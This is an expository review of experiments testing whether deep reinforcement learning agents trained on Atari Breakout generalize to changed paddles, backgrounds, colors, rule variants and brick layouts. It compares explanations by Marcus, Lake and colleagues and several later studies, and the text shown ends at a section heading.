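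A standard A3C network probably fails when the paddle is raised because only its early layers are convolutional. They pass their output to a layer with separate weights for each screen position, and the weights for the higher row were never trained with a paddle there. The network might therefore detect the raised paddle but have no useful response to it. If so, the fault would lie in the connection between the object's position and the action, and "it doesn't know what a paddle is" would describe it poorly. Researchers could check this by measuring whether the paddle's height can be read from the early layers.

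Elsewhere in the paper, Marcus distinguishes interpolation (generalizing between known examples) from extrapolation (generalizing beyond them). He argues that neural networks generalize well only when the test data are similar enough to the training data for interpolation. The paddle had only one height in Vicarious's training game, so there was nothing to interpolate between. Marcus's general theory therefore predicts the failure from the training data alone, without the claim about concepts.

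This brings him closer to the training-variation explanation than his remarks on Breakout suggest, though he would still disagree with its supporters about the remedy. On his account, an agent trained with the paddle at many heights should handle new heights within that range but fail outside it, because it would have learned more examples rather than the idea of a paddle.

### The Schema Network's narrow range

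Marcus didn't present the Schema Network as a solution. In a footnote, he says it can handle several variations of Breakout, "albeit apparently without the multi-game generality of DeepMind's Atari system". DeepMind had trained that system, DQN, on 49 games with the same network design and settings, and it reached human level or better on 29 of them.

By then Vicarious had also tried its system on Space Invaders and on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes blocks onto targets. To handle Space Invaders, Vicarious added rules for objects that appear and disappear, filtered out unpredictable events and switched to a different planning method. It described the engineering effort as relatively small and hoped to extend the system to many other Atari-like games. But it acknowledged that a wider range of variations could require better representation, planning and learning methods.

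The two systems were general in different ways. DQN's learning method worked on many games, but DeepMind trained a new network for each one, and a trained network had no evident use in other games. The Schema Network's learned rules carried over to new layouts of the same game, but its designers had to supply the objects and adapt the method for a different game. Vicarious's experiment tested only transfer within a single game, which was its own system's strength.

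### The earlier critique by Lake and colleagues

Cognitive scientists had made a similar complaint about Atari agents before Vicarious published its test. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Brenden Lake and three colleagues, appeared as a preprint in April 2016 and in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* the following year. Its main Atari example is Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DQN trained on about 924 hours of play, almost 500 times as much as the professional gamer it was compared with, and scored less than a tenth as much. Two of the team watched two minutes of expert play each and then beat the professional's average score within 20 minutes of practice. Improved versions of DQN later reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but one of them was still close to random play after two hours.

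Lake and colleagues wrote that changing the colors of objects or the goal of the game "would have devastating consequences" for DQN unless it was retrained, but they offered no experiment to support this. Vicarious changed the layout of a different game and tested a different agent, so its result does not directly test their claim, though people often read it as confirmation.

Lake and colleagues also list new goals that a person could adopt at once, such as getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible or beating a friend by only a little. A standard DQN agent can't adopt these goals, however much it has learned about Frostbite, because it has no input that could specify a new goal. Like the wall in Breakout, these goals test whether an agent can produce a new strategy without new rewards. They are good evidence that people have an ability DQN lacks, but weaker evidence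 about how DQN represents the game.

An anonymous reviewer, whom Lake and colleagues paraphrase, made the training objection most clearly. The reviewer argued that people and DQN "may be better seen as solving different tasks", since a person arrives with years of experience of related problems and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and called this another way of putting their own point. They thought machines should face the kind of task that people face, bringing knowledge from earlier problems to each new one. They took no position on whether designers should build that knowledge in or let the machine learn it.

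Their critique therefore fits the training-variation explanation better than Marcus's does. They were also more cautious than Marcus about what happens inside the network, writing that DQN "probably" doesn't divide a Frostbite screen into stable objects and that it can be hard to tell exactly how a network solves a task.

DeepMind's researchers accepted much of the diagnosis. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick (2017) agreed that model-based reasoning is essential to humanlike intelligence, but argued that agents should learn their own models rather than rely on engineers to configure them in detail. The reply doesn't discuss Vicarious, but the point applies to the Schema Network, which learned its rules from data but was given its objects. In *Ingredients of intelligence*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) answered that many commentators found their list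 of ingredients helpful and disagreed mainly about where the ingredients come from and how they are structured. So even DeepMind's researchers didn't defend model-free learning as sufficient, and the dispute was over how much of the solution people should design by hand.

### How the claim spread

Marcus's paper set off an argument among deep learning researchers within 72 hours, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). The argument was mostly about the field as a whole. The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* quotes a tweet by the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who was disappointed that Marcus had barely addressed achievements such as machine translation and had played down others. His complaint did not address the interpretation of the Breakout experiment.

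Summaries of the paper soon dropped its details. In March 2018 the blog Thinking Complete condensed this part of Marcus's argument to "if a task is perturbed even in minor ways, deep learning breaks", and presented this as showing that deep learning doesn't really learn the underlying concepts. That statement omits Breakout, A3C and reinforcement learning, and turns a finding about one agent trained on one version of a game into a general claim about deep learning. Marcus had been more careful, writing that the solutions of deep reinforcement learning are "often" extremely superficial and adding "thus far" to the heading.

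An undated article on the semiconductor website SemiWiki misdescribes the wall test as "moving the location of a wall", when Vicarious had added one. This makes the change sound much smaller, since an agent that could already deal with a wall in one place might reasonably be expected to deal with it in another. The article also writes as if the agent that tunneled were the same one that failed, and says that success rates "drop dramatically" without mentioning the missing baseline.

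By 2023 leading deep learning researchers were making much the same criticism. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) wrote that systems that outperform people at games like Breakout can fail catastrophically after a slight change to the rules or to a few pixels. Their co-authors included the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and Timothy Lillicrap, who had co-written the A3C paper. The only source they cite for this failure is the 2017 work on adversarial examples, which supports the claim about pixels but not the one about rules.

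Zador and colleagues wrote that the agents learn a mapping from pixels to actions that "need not involve" an understanding of objects or physics, a careful wording that allows that it sometimes might. They also described the problem as an inability to handle situations that never appeared in the training data. Their account therefore combined the pixel-pattern and training-variation explanations, as Vicarious had done in 2017.

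Marcus broadened his criticism to deep reinforcement learning as a whole. DeepLearning.AI's 2019 newsletter item *DeepMind Results Raise Questions* reports his suggestion that the field was a dead end that took money from more promising approaches, such as those based on cognitive science. It cites slow progress toward general intelligence and toward practical goals like self-driving cars. The Breakout experiment provides little evidence about this broader claim. A dead end would mean that better training couldn't fix the problem, and the experiment tested agents that had seen only one layout.

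## Breakout with a changed background and unchanged rules

Unlike raising the paddle, drawing a shape on the background of Breakout changes only the image. Shani Gamrian and Yoav Goldberg tested this change in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019.

An A3C agent with a recurrent memory scored 302 after training for 43 million frames. The same network then played, with no further training, four versions of Breakout with added shapes that had no effect on play. The last column of the table gives the scores after a repair that left the policy unchanged.

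| Version | Added to the background | Score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant Rectangle | A brick-sized rectangle in a fixed place | 3 | 362 |
| Moving Square | A square that switches among three places every 1,000 steps | 0 | 300 |
| Green Lines | Green lines of different sizes | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | Diagonal lines on the left side | 0 | 338 |

Each score comes from a single test game, but the drop is too large to be bad luck. Unlike Vicarious, Gamrian and Goldberg also published the score on the original game, so we can set an upper limit on how much skill carried over. Random play can't score below zero on the Atari game, so the agent kept at most 1% of its advantage over random play.

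### Further training on the altered games

Gamrian and Goldberg next tried fine-tuning. They compared an agent that learned each altered game from scratch with four that started from the trained network:

- **Full fine-tuning** copied every layer and continued to train all of them.
- **Random output** did the same but gave the output layers new random weights.
- **Partial fine-tuning** copied every layer but froze the first three convolutional layers, which detect visual features.
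- **Partial random** copied and froze those three layers and gave the rest new random weights.

Each agent trained for 60 million frames, and the researchers averaged three runs. At best, the copied networks took as long to train as a new one. With the rectangle, agents that started from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while those that started from the trained network struggled to pass 200, and their scores varied widely from run to run.

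Gamrian and Goldberg blame overfitting, meaning that the network had learned the details of the original images too closely. That could explain the results with frozen layers, which can't learn to ignore a rectangle. It explains the results of full fine-tuning less well, because every weight was free to change. The trained agent may also explore too little. A policy that gives one action a probability of 0.99 chooses a different action once in a hundred decisions, while a new network that chooses evenly among four actions would do so 75 times. If the trained agent strongly prefers the wrong actions on the altered frames, it may take a long time to find out what works.

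The paper describes its results as consistent with an earlier experiment on Pong, but the two sets of results agree only in part. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, introduced the transfer method that Vicarious later compared with its Schema Network. They trained A3C on one version of Pong and then on others, which had a black or white background, fixed visual noise, or a shrunken or flipped picture. They measured the average score throughout training as a percentage of the score of an agent trained from scratch. Retraining only the output layer gave a mean of 35%, while retraining the whole network gave 181%. Their Progressive Network, which links two networks, reached 209%.

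Full fine-tuning worked well on Pong and failed on Breakout. Part of the difference may arise because Rusu and colleagues averaged only the best three of 25 runs, which would hide fine-tuned agents that got stuck. Even on Pong, the evidence is mixed. In *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation* (2018), starting from weights trained on ordinary Pong gave the worst transfer of the methods compared, and it slowed learning when the colors were inverted. The failure of fine-tuning on Breakout is therefore weak evidence about model-free agents in general.

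Rusu and colleagues also measured which layers the new network reused. After a horizontal flip, it reused the convolutional layers but had to relearn most of the next layer, because the ball and paddle were in new places. This fits the idea that an agent facing a raised paddle still detects objects but fails to turn their positions into the right actions. After a switch to noisy images, the network had to relearn some of its earliest filters, so different visual changes can break different parts of an agent.

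### Translating unfamiliar frames into familiar ones

The repair changes what the policy receives and leaves its weights alone. It works in four steps:

1. An untrained agent plays the original game and the altered one, and the researchers collect the frames, including 100,000 from the altered game.
2. They train a network, $G$, to turn altered frames into ordinary ones, and a second network to do the reverse. These form part of a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which each translator learns to produce images that another network can't distinguish from real frames. The two collections contain no matching pairs, so the training also requires that translating a frame and then translating it back should recover the original.
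3. At intervals, the trained agent plays the altered game through the current version of $G$. The researchers keep the version that earns the highest score.
4. From then on, the agent receives $G(t)$ in place of each altered frame $t$, and its action goes to the altered game as usual.

The scores of 300 to 362 are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many versions of the translator. The 362 therefore doesn't show that the agent played better with the rectangle than without it. Using CycleGAN, an alternative translation method, the agent scored only 26 points with the rectangle, but between 253 and 360 on the other three versions. But picking a good translator can't give a policy a skill it lacks, so the network must already have been able to score about 300 points.

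Gamrian and Goldberg call this zero-shot transfer, since the policy gets no further training. It doesn't meet the strict definition, because the translator learns from frames of the altered game and the researchers select the translator using scores from that game.

The ball disappeared from some of the translated frames, and bricks were missing or smudged in others. The agent still scored 300, so the same policy that failed because of one rectangle could tolerate a fair amount of damage to the bricks.

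*R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) tried a similar repair inside the network. It split each agent into an encoder, which processes the image, and a controller, which chooses the action. It described each image by its similarity to a set of reference images, so that a controller trained with one background color could work with an encoder trained on another. In CarRacing, a simple driving game, the recombined agents averaged 776 to 810 points, close to the 797 to 832 of agents left whole. In Breakout they averaged only 14 to 71, compared with 77 to 146 for whole agents. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that small errors do more harm in Atari games than in driving, where the agent can correct them. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) instead mapped one encoder's output directly onto another's, and its recombined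 agents also matched whole agents in CarRacing. In Breakout, separating vision from control is evidently harder when the two are joined inside the network.

### Where the failure lies

A theorem in Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), *KAGE-Bench*, makes the logic of the background test precise. Let $s$ be the true state of the game, $o$ the image, and $O_\xi(o\mid s)$ the probability of that image in that state under a visual setting $\xi$, such as a particular background. The policy then behaves in state $s$ as

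$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s)=\sum_o \pi(a\mid o)\,O_\xi(o\mid s)$$

If the rules and rewards are unchanged, the score under the new visual setting equals the score $\pi_\xi$ would earn in the original game. The theorem covers policies that react only to the current observation, but the same reasoning extends to an agent with memory if we replace $s$ with the history of the game.

The rectangle made the agent play ordinary Breakout very badly, and nothing else could have lowered its score. A perfect translator would recover the ordinary frame in every state, which would restore the agent's original behavior and score. The actual translator came close enough to show that the control strategy was intact and that the failure lay in how the network processed the image. This is the clearest support so far for the pixel-pattern explanation, at least for its claim that the policy depends on familiar images.

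The agent's failure and its recovery with the translator don't prove that the network had no representation of objects. Gamrian and Goldberg wrote only that it "does not necessarily learn the game's concepts". If the network did keep track of the ball and paddle, but the rectangle corrupted that information, the agent would still fail, and would still recover with the translator.

The result is also what the training-variation explanation predicts, because the background never varied in training. The way networks learn suggests a mechanism. If a weight $w_i$ multiplies an input $x_i$, then the gradient of the training loss $L$ is

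$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\delta\,x_i$$

where $\delta$ is the error signal that reaches that unit. Suppose a feature detector never responds at a certain spot on the screen during training, so that $x_i$ is always zero. The weight then never changes from its random starting value. If a rectangle later activates the detector at that spot, the network adds an arbitrary number to its calculation. Nothing in training gave it a reason to do otherwise.

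The Breakout agent had never learned to withstand a change in the background, which is different from using the background as a shortcut. A black background that never changes can't predict the right action, so the agent had nothing to gain by relying on it. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that did seem to learn such a shortcut in Sonic the Hedgehog, where it earns reward for moving to the right. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output, marked the timer and the clouds. Both change as the character advances, so they carry information about progress.

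Agents trained from scratch on the rectangle version scored more than 300 points, so a rectangle that is present from the start of training does not prevent model-free learning. But each agent trained on only one altered game, and a policy that has learned to play with one rectangle might still fail with another.

### Why translation wouldn't solve a raised paddle or a wall

The repair relies on every altered frame having an ordinary counterpart in which the same action is right. Raising the paddle breaks that match. If a translator drew the paddle in its old row and left the ball where it was, the policy would receive an image in which the ball had farther to fall than it really did, and the paddle could arrive late.

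Translation is therefore a useful experiment on the raised paddle, even though it doesn't solve the problem. It would remove the unfamiliar paddle pixels and leave the change in timing. If the score recovered, the image would have been the main problem. If it didn't, timing would be a likely cause, provided that the translator drew the ball and paddle accurately.

If the wall were real, translating the image into a familiar frame would erase it. The ball would appear to reverse direction in empty space, and the policy would have no information for aiming around the wall. At best, the agent would play as if the wall weren't there.

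Gamrian and Goldberg had a similar problem in Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game. Their agent scored over 10,000 on the first level and zero on the other three. Translation raised the scores on those three levels to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. But the later levels contained colored cars worth 1,000 points each, and the translator often rendered them as the red cars of level 1, which the agent had learned to avoid. The researchers had to train new agents, using the translated play as demonstrations, to pass 10,000 points on the later levels.

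### Color changes and masked backgrounds

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and then changed the colors on the screen. Changing the colors of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any agent. Changing the brick colors ruined the performance of DQN and its variant QR-DQN but barely affected A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, or PPO, a later method of the same family. Bricks accounted for about 60% of the saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents and 20% in the others.

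Neither explanation fully accounts for these results. The wall's color never varied in training, yet the agents tolerated a new color. All four algorithms used the same network design and the same game, so lack of variation can't by itself explain why only two failed with the new bricks. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn. How an agent learns, as well as what varied in its training, affects what it ignores.

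If irrelevant pixels cause the trouble, removing them may help. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, used object-detection software to black out everything except the objects, and trained PPO agents on the masked images. They compared four kinds of mask. Object masks keep each object's appearance, and binary masks replace every object with a white box. Class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate image. The table gives average Breakout scores for agents trained only on the ordinary game.

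| Input | Ordinary game | All bricks red | Paddle and ball redder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale pixels | 290 | 306 | 52 |
| Object masks | 324 | 315 | 171 |
| Binary masks | 360 | 347 | 349 |
| Class masks | 271 | 279 | 289 |
| Planes | 380 | 374 | 374 |

Red bricks did little damage to any of these agents. A DQN agent's score even rose with red bricks, from 177 to 277, so the harm that Beylier and colleagues found may depend on the particular colors. Recoloring the paddle and ball cut the pixel agent's score by 82%, while the three masks that discard color prevented almost all of that loss. This is partly by construction, since a color change can't affect an agent that never receives color. Shapes drawn on the background wouldn't affect the masked agents either, as long as the software didn't treat a brick-sized rectangle as a brick.

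Masking also removes the unreliable pixels from the input. Vicarious's entity input left the color image in place, so A3C could still respond to those pixels.

But whoever designs the masks must know which pixels are irrelevant. In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river, and the masks remove the river. Agents with masks did as well as the pixel agent on the usual course, probably because they had learned its shape through play. When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river, the masked agents fell from around 8,000 points to between 2,700 and 2,950, while the pixel agent fell only from 7,849 to 6,689. Masking out a wall in Breakout could do similar harm. The masks also did not reliably protect agents when objects behaved differently.

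The visual changes that hurt an agent most differ between games. In the platform game that Cherepanov and colleagues built, new backgrounds often severely reduced a PPO agent's performance, while changes to the player's appearance had relatively little effect. In Breakout, the damaging change was recoloring the player's paddle and the ball.

An alternative that requires less knowledge of the game is to vary the background during training, but this can make learning harder. In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) replaced the black backgrounds of Atari games with driving videos and found that agents learned much less in many of the 16 games. They drew the training and test videos from the same set of 840, so even the successes don't show that an agent could ignore a new video. Ricciardi and colleagues did test a new background, in CarRacing.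 Agents trained on three colors of grass averaged 839 points on green and 900 on red, but only 158 on blue, which they had never encountered.

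## Breakout with changed rules, ball angles and brick layouts

Drawing a rectangle on the background changes only how Breakout looks. Researchers could test changes to the game itself without writing a new one, because Atari put 24 versions on the original cartridge, and the ALE includes them all. In some, the paddle is narrower, the wall is invisible or the ball passes through the bricks. Atari's designers chose these changes to challenge people who already played the standard game, decades before anyone trained a neural network on it, so they had no reason to favor one kind of agent. But none of the 24 versions raises the paddle or adds a wall in the middle of the screen, so testing agents on them doesn't repeat Vicarious's 2017 test.

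### DQN and the invisible wall

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling published the first results on these versions in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018). They trained DQN on standard Breakout for 50 million frames, then tested it on a version whose bricks are invisible except for a brief flash when the ball hits them.

Over five training runs, DQN trained on the standard game averaged 72.5 points on that game and 43.4 with the invisible wall. An agent that repeats a single action gets about 2 points on either version, so DQN kept roughly 59% of its advantage over that baseline. DQN trained on the invisible version from the start averaged 67.6, but its scores varied so widely between runs that its lead over DQN trained on the standard game is only about 1.6 standard errors.

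Farebrother and colleagues concluded that DQN generalizes poorly. Their results on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, support this more strongly than their results on Breakout. DQN's Freeway score halved when some cars began to change speed, although nothing on the screen looked new. Breakout with an invisible wall is a milder case, probably because the ball and paddle look the same and the agent can return the ball without seeing the bricks.

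The team also tried *regularization*, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. They combined dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, with a penalty of $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ added to the training loss. Here $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ is a small constant (0.0001). The penalty pushes weights toward zero unless they help the network's predictions. Regularization improved transfer on Freeway, the game on which the team had tuned its settings, but on Breakout's invisible wall it lowered the average from 43.4 to 31.0.

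But regularization also lowered the score on the standard game, from 72.5 to 34.1, so the regularized agent kept about 92% of its advantage over repeating one action when the bricks disappeared. Whether regularization helped depends on whether we compare the agents' scores or the share of its advantage that each agent kept.

Regularization helped more clearly when the agents trained further on the invisible version. After 10 million more frames, the ordinary network averaged 11.5 points, well below its zero-shot score. After 50 million, it averaged 69.1, about the same as an agent trained from scratch. The regularized network averaged 48.2 and 96.1 at the same two points. When the team kept only its visual layers and gave the rest new random weights, it reached 63.7. This suggests that the later layers, which turn what the network detects into action values, had also learned something that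 carried over.

### A stronger agent on all 24 versions

In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) tested Rainbow-IQN on all 24 versions of Breakout. Rainbow-IQN is a descendant of DQN that combines several later improvements and estimates a range of possible future scores instead of a single average. It trained on the standard game for 200 million steps and averaged 265 points. The team then tested it on the other 23 versions with no further training. For comparison, they trained a separate agent on each version for the same number of steps.

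The paddle is either its usual width or a quarter narrower. The rules are standard, timed or Breakthru. In the timed game, the player must clear one wall as fast as possible, and the screen displays the time instead of the score. In Breakthru, the ball passes through the bricks instead of bouncing off them. Some versions also let the player steer the ball in flight, others let the player catch it and release it more slowly, and others make the wall invisible. The table gives average scores for the versions without steering or catching.

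| Version | Usual paddle, standard-game agent | Usual paddle, specialist | Narrow paddle, standard-game agent | Narrow paddle, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 264.6 | 264.6 (same agent) | 86.1 | 155.8 |
| Standard, invisible wall | 22.0 | 247.0 | 15.2 | 166.3 |
| Timed | 116.9 | 71.9 | 62.9 | 55.5 |
| Timed, invisible wall | 50.2 | 82.4 | 35.3 | 63.2 |
| Breakthru | 316.5 | 386.3 | 260.5 | 353.2 |
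| Breakthru, invisible wall | 197.6 | 385.6 | 219.3 | 361.9 |

Rusu and colleagues found more zero-shot transfer in Breakout than in the other two games they tested. Across the 23 altered versions of Breakout, the standard-game agent's median score was 58% of the specialist's, compared with 9% for Space Invaders and 3% for Freeway.

On four versions of Breakout, all of them timed, the standard-game agent outscored the specialist, in one case by 92%. The timed specialists were poor, which makes these wins less impressive. On the plain timed game, an agent trained from scratch for only 10 million steps averaged 82.4, while the specialist averaged 71.9 after 200 million. The standard-game agent's score fell by more than half when it switched to the timed game. The one-wall limit probably explains little of this drop, since a full wall is worth 432 points and the agent averaged 265 on the standard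 game. The unfamiliar digits at the top of the screen might have confused it, but they can't be the whole explanation, because it averaged 253.5 with the same kind of display in a timed version with one of the ball-handling extras.

The agent scored higher on Breakthru than on standard Breakout. It had never trained with a ball that passes through bricks, but its old policy still worked, and each return now broke more bricks.

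The narrow paddle cut the agent's score from 264.6 to 86.1. Part of that loss reflects a harder game, since a specialist scored only 155.8. By this comparison, about 109 of the lost points came from the added difficulty and about 70 from the agent's failure to adapt. This split is approximate because the specialists weren't perfect players.

The invisible wall lowered Rainbow-IQN's score much more than DQN's. Rainbow-IQN averaged 22 points, about half of DQN's 43, although it had scored more than three times as much on the standard game. The invisible version isn't much harder to learn, since its specialist averaged 247. Rainbow-IQN may have lost more because it had learned to choose its shots based on the bricks it could see, while DQN did little more than keep the ball in play. But this is only a guess, because the two teams used different algorithms, networks and training lengths.

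Agents did even worse when they trained on altered versions and were tested on the standard game. Three specialists had trained with a narrow paddle and an invisible wall, one under each set of rules. On the standard game, with its wider paddle and visible wall, they averaged between 2.6 and 3.4 points, about as much as an agent that repeats one action. The wider paddle can't have been the main problem, because the specialist in standard rules averaged 83 points with it when the wall stayed invisible. These agents had seen bricks only in brief flashes, so a full wall probably harmed them as a rectangle harmed Gamrian and Goldberg's agent, by activating weights that training had barely changed. A visible wall should make the game easier, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* documents similar drops in score on other simplified games.

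### How the changes combine

Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance to work out which changes mattered. This statistical method separates the effect of each change on its own from the *interaction* between changes, which is whatever the separate effects don't account for. If two changes $A$ and $B$ had independent effects, the score with both would be

$$S_{AB}=S_0+(S_A-S_0)+(S_B-S_0)$$

where $S_0$ is the score on the standard game and $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores with one change each. For example, the invisible wall alone cost the agent 242.6 points, and Breakthru alone gained it 51.9. Together they should have left it with about 74 points, but it averaged 198. In Breakthru one return can break several bricks, so an agent that can't see where to aim still scores well if it keeps the ball in play.

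Other combinations did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. The agent reached 55% of the specialist's score with the narrow paddle alone, and 51% or 67% with the usual paddle and one of the two ball-handling extras. If these losses had simply multiplied, it would have scored 28% or 37% with the narrow paddle and an extra, but it scored 13% or 18%.

In Breakout, paddle width, rules and extras all had statistically significant effects, and so did their interactions. The analysis describes the losses but can't predict new ones, because its model has as many adjustable terms as there are versions (24) and can therefore match every average exactly. The interactions show that the separate effects don't simply add up, so we can't estimate what a raised paddle and a middle wall would do together from how an agent copes with each alone.

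A little further training recovered much of the lost score. After 10 million steps with the narrow paddle, the standard-game agent went from 86 to 198 points and passed the specialist. With the invisible wall it went from 22 to 70, while an agent trained from scratch for as long reached only 6. Some of this gain came simply from training longer, since another 10 million steps on the standard game also raised the score there from 265 to 342. Still, fine-tuning worked far better here than it had for Gamrian and Goldberg. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also fine-tuned agents on changed modes of Atari games, including Breakout, and concluded that a new mode differs little from the game an agent has already trained on. The cartridge versions are therefore a fairly easy test for agents that can train further.

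### Launch angles

The cartridge limits researchers to the versions that Atari chose. *Toybox* reimplements Breakout so that researchers can pause it at any moment, move or remove objects, and let play continue. To check that the new version is a fair substitute, the paper compares agents trained on it and on the ALE game with three algorithms, ten times each, and finds similar scores. It then tests one agent, trained with PPO for 50 million steps, in situations set up by hand.

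In the first test, the ball was launched at each of 72 angles, five degrees apart. The agent had trained with only a few of these launch angles. It scored from most of the 72, although its results varied considerably. It never scored when the ball started horizontally, but no player could have, because the game has no gravity and the ball keeps bouncing from side to side.

The agent also had trouble with some vertical launches. It kept the center of the paddle exactly under the ball, so the ball went straight up and down and the agent made no progress. *Toybox* calls this "entirely unlike human gameplay". We would expect it from a simple policy of staying under the ball, which can return balls from almost any angle but doesn't include deliberately hitting them off-center.

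The team took the result as a sign that agents can succeed with balls at angles they may never have seen in training. That may overstate the result, because a launch angle can be new even if the ball's direction isn't. In ordinary play the ball leaves the paddle at many different angles and bounces off the walls, so the agent had probably practiced with most of these directions, just not at the start of a game. The test therefore supports the training-variation explanation, because the agent coped with a kind of change that its training had already included.

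### The nearly finished tunnel

The second test was about tunneling, the strategy DQN is famous for. For each brick in the wall, the team removed every other brick in its column and measured how long the agent took to hit the remaining one. An agent that recognized an almost finished tunnel and aimed for it should have hit the last brick quickly wherever the column was, or at least about equally quickly on the left and right sides.

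The PPO agent did neither. It cleared one column near the center very quickly and the column to its left a little more slowly, along with some bricks at the upper left. Most of the others took longer, all about the same time. The researchers watched it play and saw it send the ball to the same places whatever the brick layout.

This is better evidence about tunneling than the video of DQN because it distinguishes a habit of hitting one place from a response to the tunnel itself. But it comes from a single PPO agent, and DQN or a PPO agent with different starting weights might have done better. In the team's comparison, one training run with another algorithm produced an agent that scored below 2 in every game. The test also depends on skill, since an agent might assign a high value to an almost finished tunnel but be unable to hit a particular brick on the far side of the screen.

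A fixed habit also affects what the agent sees in training. If the agent usually sends the ball to the same part of the wall, most tunnels will open there. The game allows a huge variety of brick layouts, but the agent learns only from the ones its own play produces.

### Saliency maps and moved bricks

Some of the evidence that agents aim at tunnels came from saliency maps. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the screen. In Breakout, the maps often highlight the area around a tunnel, which means that blurring this area changes the output but does not by itself show that the agent has noticed the tunnel and is aiming for it.

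Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this conclusion with the Toybox game and an agent trained with A2C. If the agent responds to the tunnel, the bright area should move with it. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. They also mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The agent would only need to mirror its actions to play this version, but the bright area around the tunnel changed in shape and intensity. The response depended on the tunnel's position on the screen.

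Atrey and colleagues measured saliency on single frames and didn't record whether the agent hit the ball toward the moved tunnel. Their result undermines one argument that agents aim at tunnels, but doesn't prove that this agent failed to aim at them. The *Toybox* test, which measured behavior, makes that failure more likely.

The team also looked at how other researchers used saliency maps, collecting 46 claims about agents' behavior from 11 papers. Forty of the claims tried to explain the behavior, but researchers had tested only three of the 46 with further experiments. In one claim that fits the *Toybox* result well, Nikulin and colleagues speculated that their Breakout agent had no high-level concept of digging a tunnel and simply aimed wherever it had hit before.

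Saliency maps can also fail to show which changes will hurt an agent. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues altered only the displayed score, by freezing it, resetting it every few steps, replacing it with random numbers or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards changed in every case, usually because it died early, so it evidently relied on the score. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same route can use the score to track its progress. Yet the saliency maps stayed much the same, and the correlation between the change in object saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.27. The team concluded that such maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool".

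### Why some changes did so little harm

The later Breakout agents did better than the one Vicarious tested, possibly because they had trained far longer and in more varied conditions.

| Agent | Training | Source of variety in training | Handled fairly well | Handled badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C (2017 study) | 200,000 frames | The agent's own random choices | Unclear, since there is no baseline | Low scores on all variants |
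| DQN | 50 million frames | A quarter of actions repeated at random | Invisible wall | Not tested |
| Rainbow-IQN | 200 million steps | A quarter of actions repeated at random | Breakthru | Invisible wall |
| PPO in Toybox | 50 million steps | Some random elements in the game | New launch angles | Aiming at a nearly finished tunnel |

Too little training can't be the whole explanation for these failures. Rainbow-IQN trained for about a thousand times as long as Vicarious's A3C and still lost 92% of its score when the bricks became invisible. Gamrian and Goldberg's agent trained for 43 million frames, and adding a single rectangle ruined its performance. Longer training gives an agent more practice with situations that occur in the standard game, which never include invisible bricks or an added rectangle.

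Randomness also has limited benefits. When the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of using its new choice, the paddle ends up in the wrong place and the agent has to recover. This should make the agent better at handling awkward positions and unusual ball paths, which A3C may rarely have encountered in Vicarious's deterministic game. But repeated actions never change the paddle's height or width, so they can't prepare an agent for those changes.

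The size of a change is also a poor predictor of how much it hurts the agent's performance. Breakthru changes a basic rule of the game, yet the agent's score went up. Gamrian and Goldberg's rectangle changed no rules and did far more harm. Both explanations of the failure therefore need qualifying, because an agent can do well on a variant it never trained on if the old actions still work and the screen still looks familiar. Breakthru meets both conditions. The rectangle and the invisible wall keep the old actions workable but make the screen unfamiliar, and a wall in the middle of the screen meets neither condition.

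Changes to the object the player controls seem to be especially harmful. With the narrow paddle, Rainbow-IQN lost two thirds of its score in Breakout. In Space Invaders, its score fell from 2,168 to 106 with a wider ship, although a specialist averaged 1,939 with the same ship. Moving the bunkers harmed Vicarious's A3C much less, so changing the player's own ship may be much worse than changing the scenery. The wider ship is the closest comparison in these results to the raised paddle, and it makes A3C's low score with the raised paddle less surprising. But a wider ship is also easier to hit, and a higher paddle gives the agent less time to react. Atrey and colleagues call this kind of change a "fat-hand" intervention, because it alters more than the researcher meant to test.

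### What a change of score can reveal

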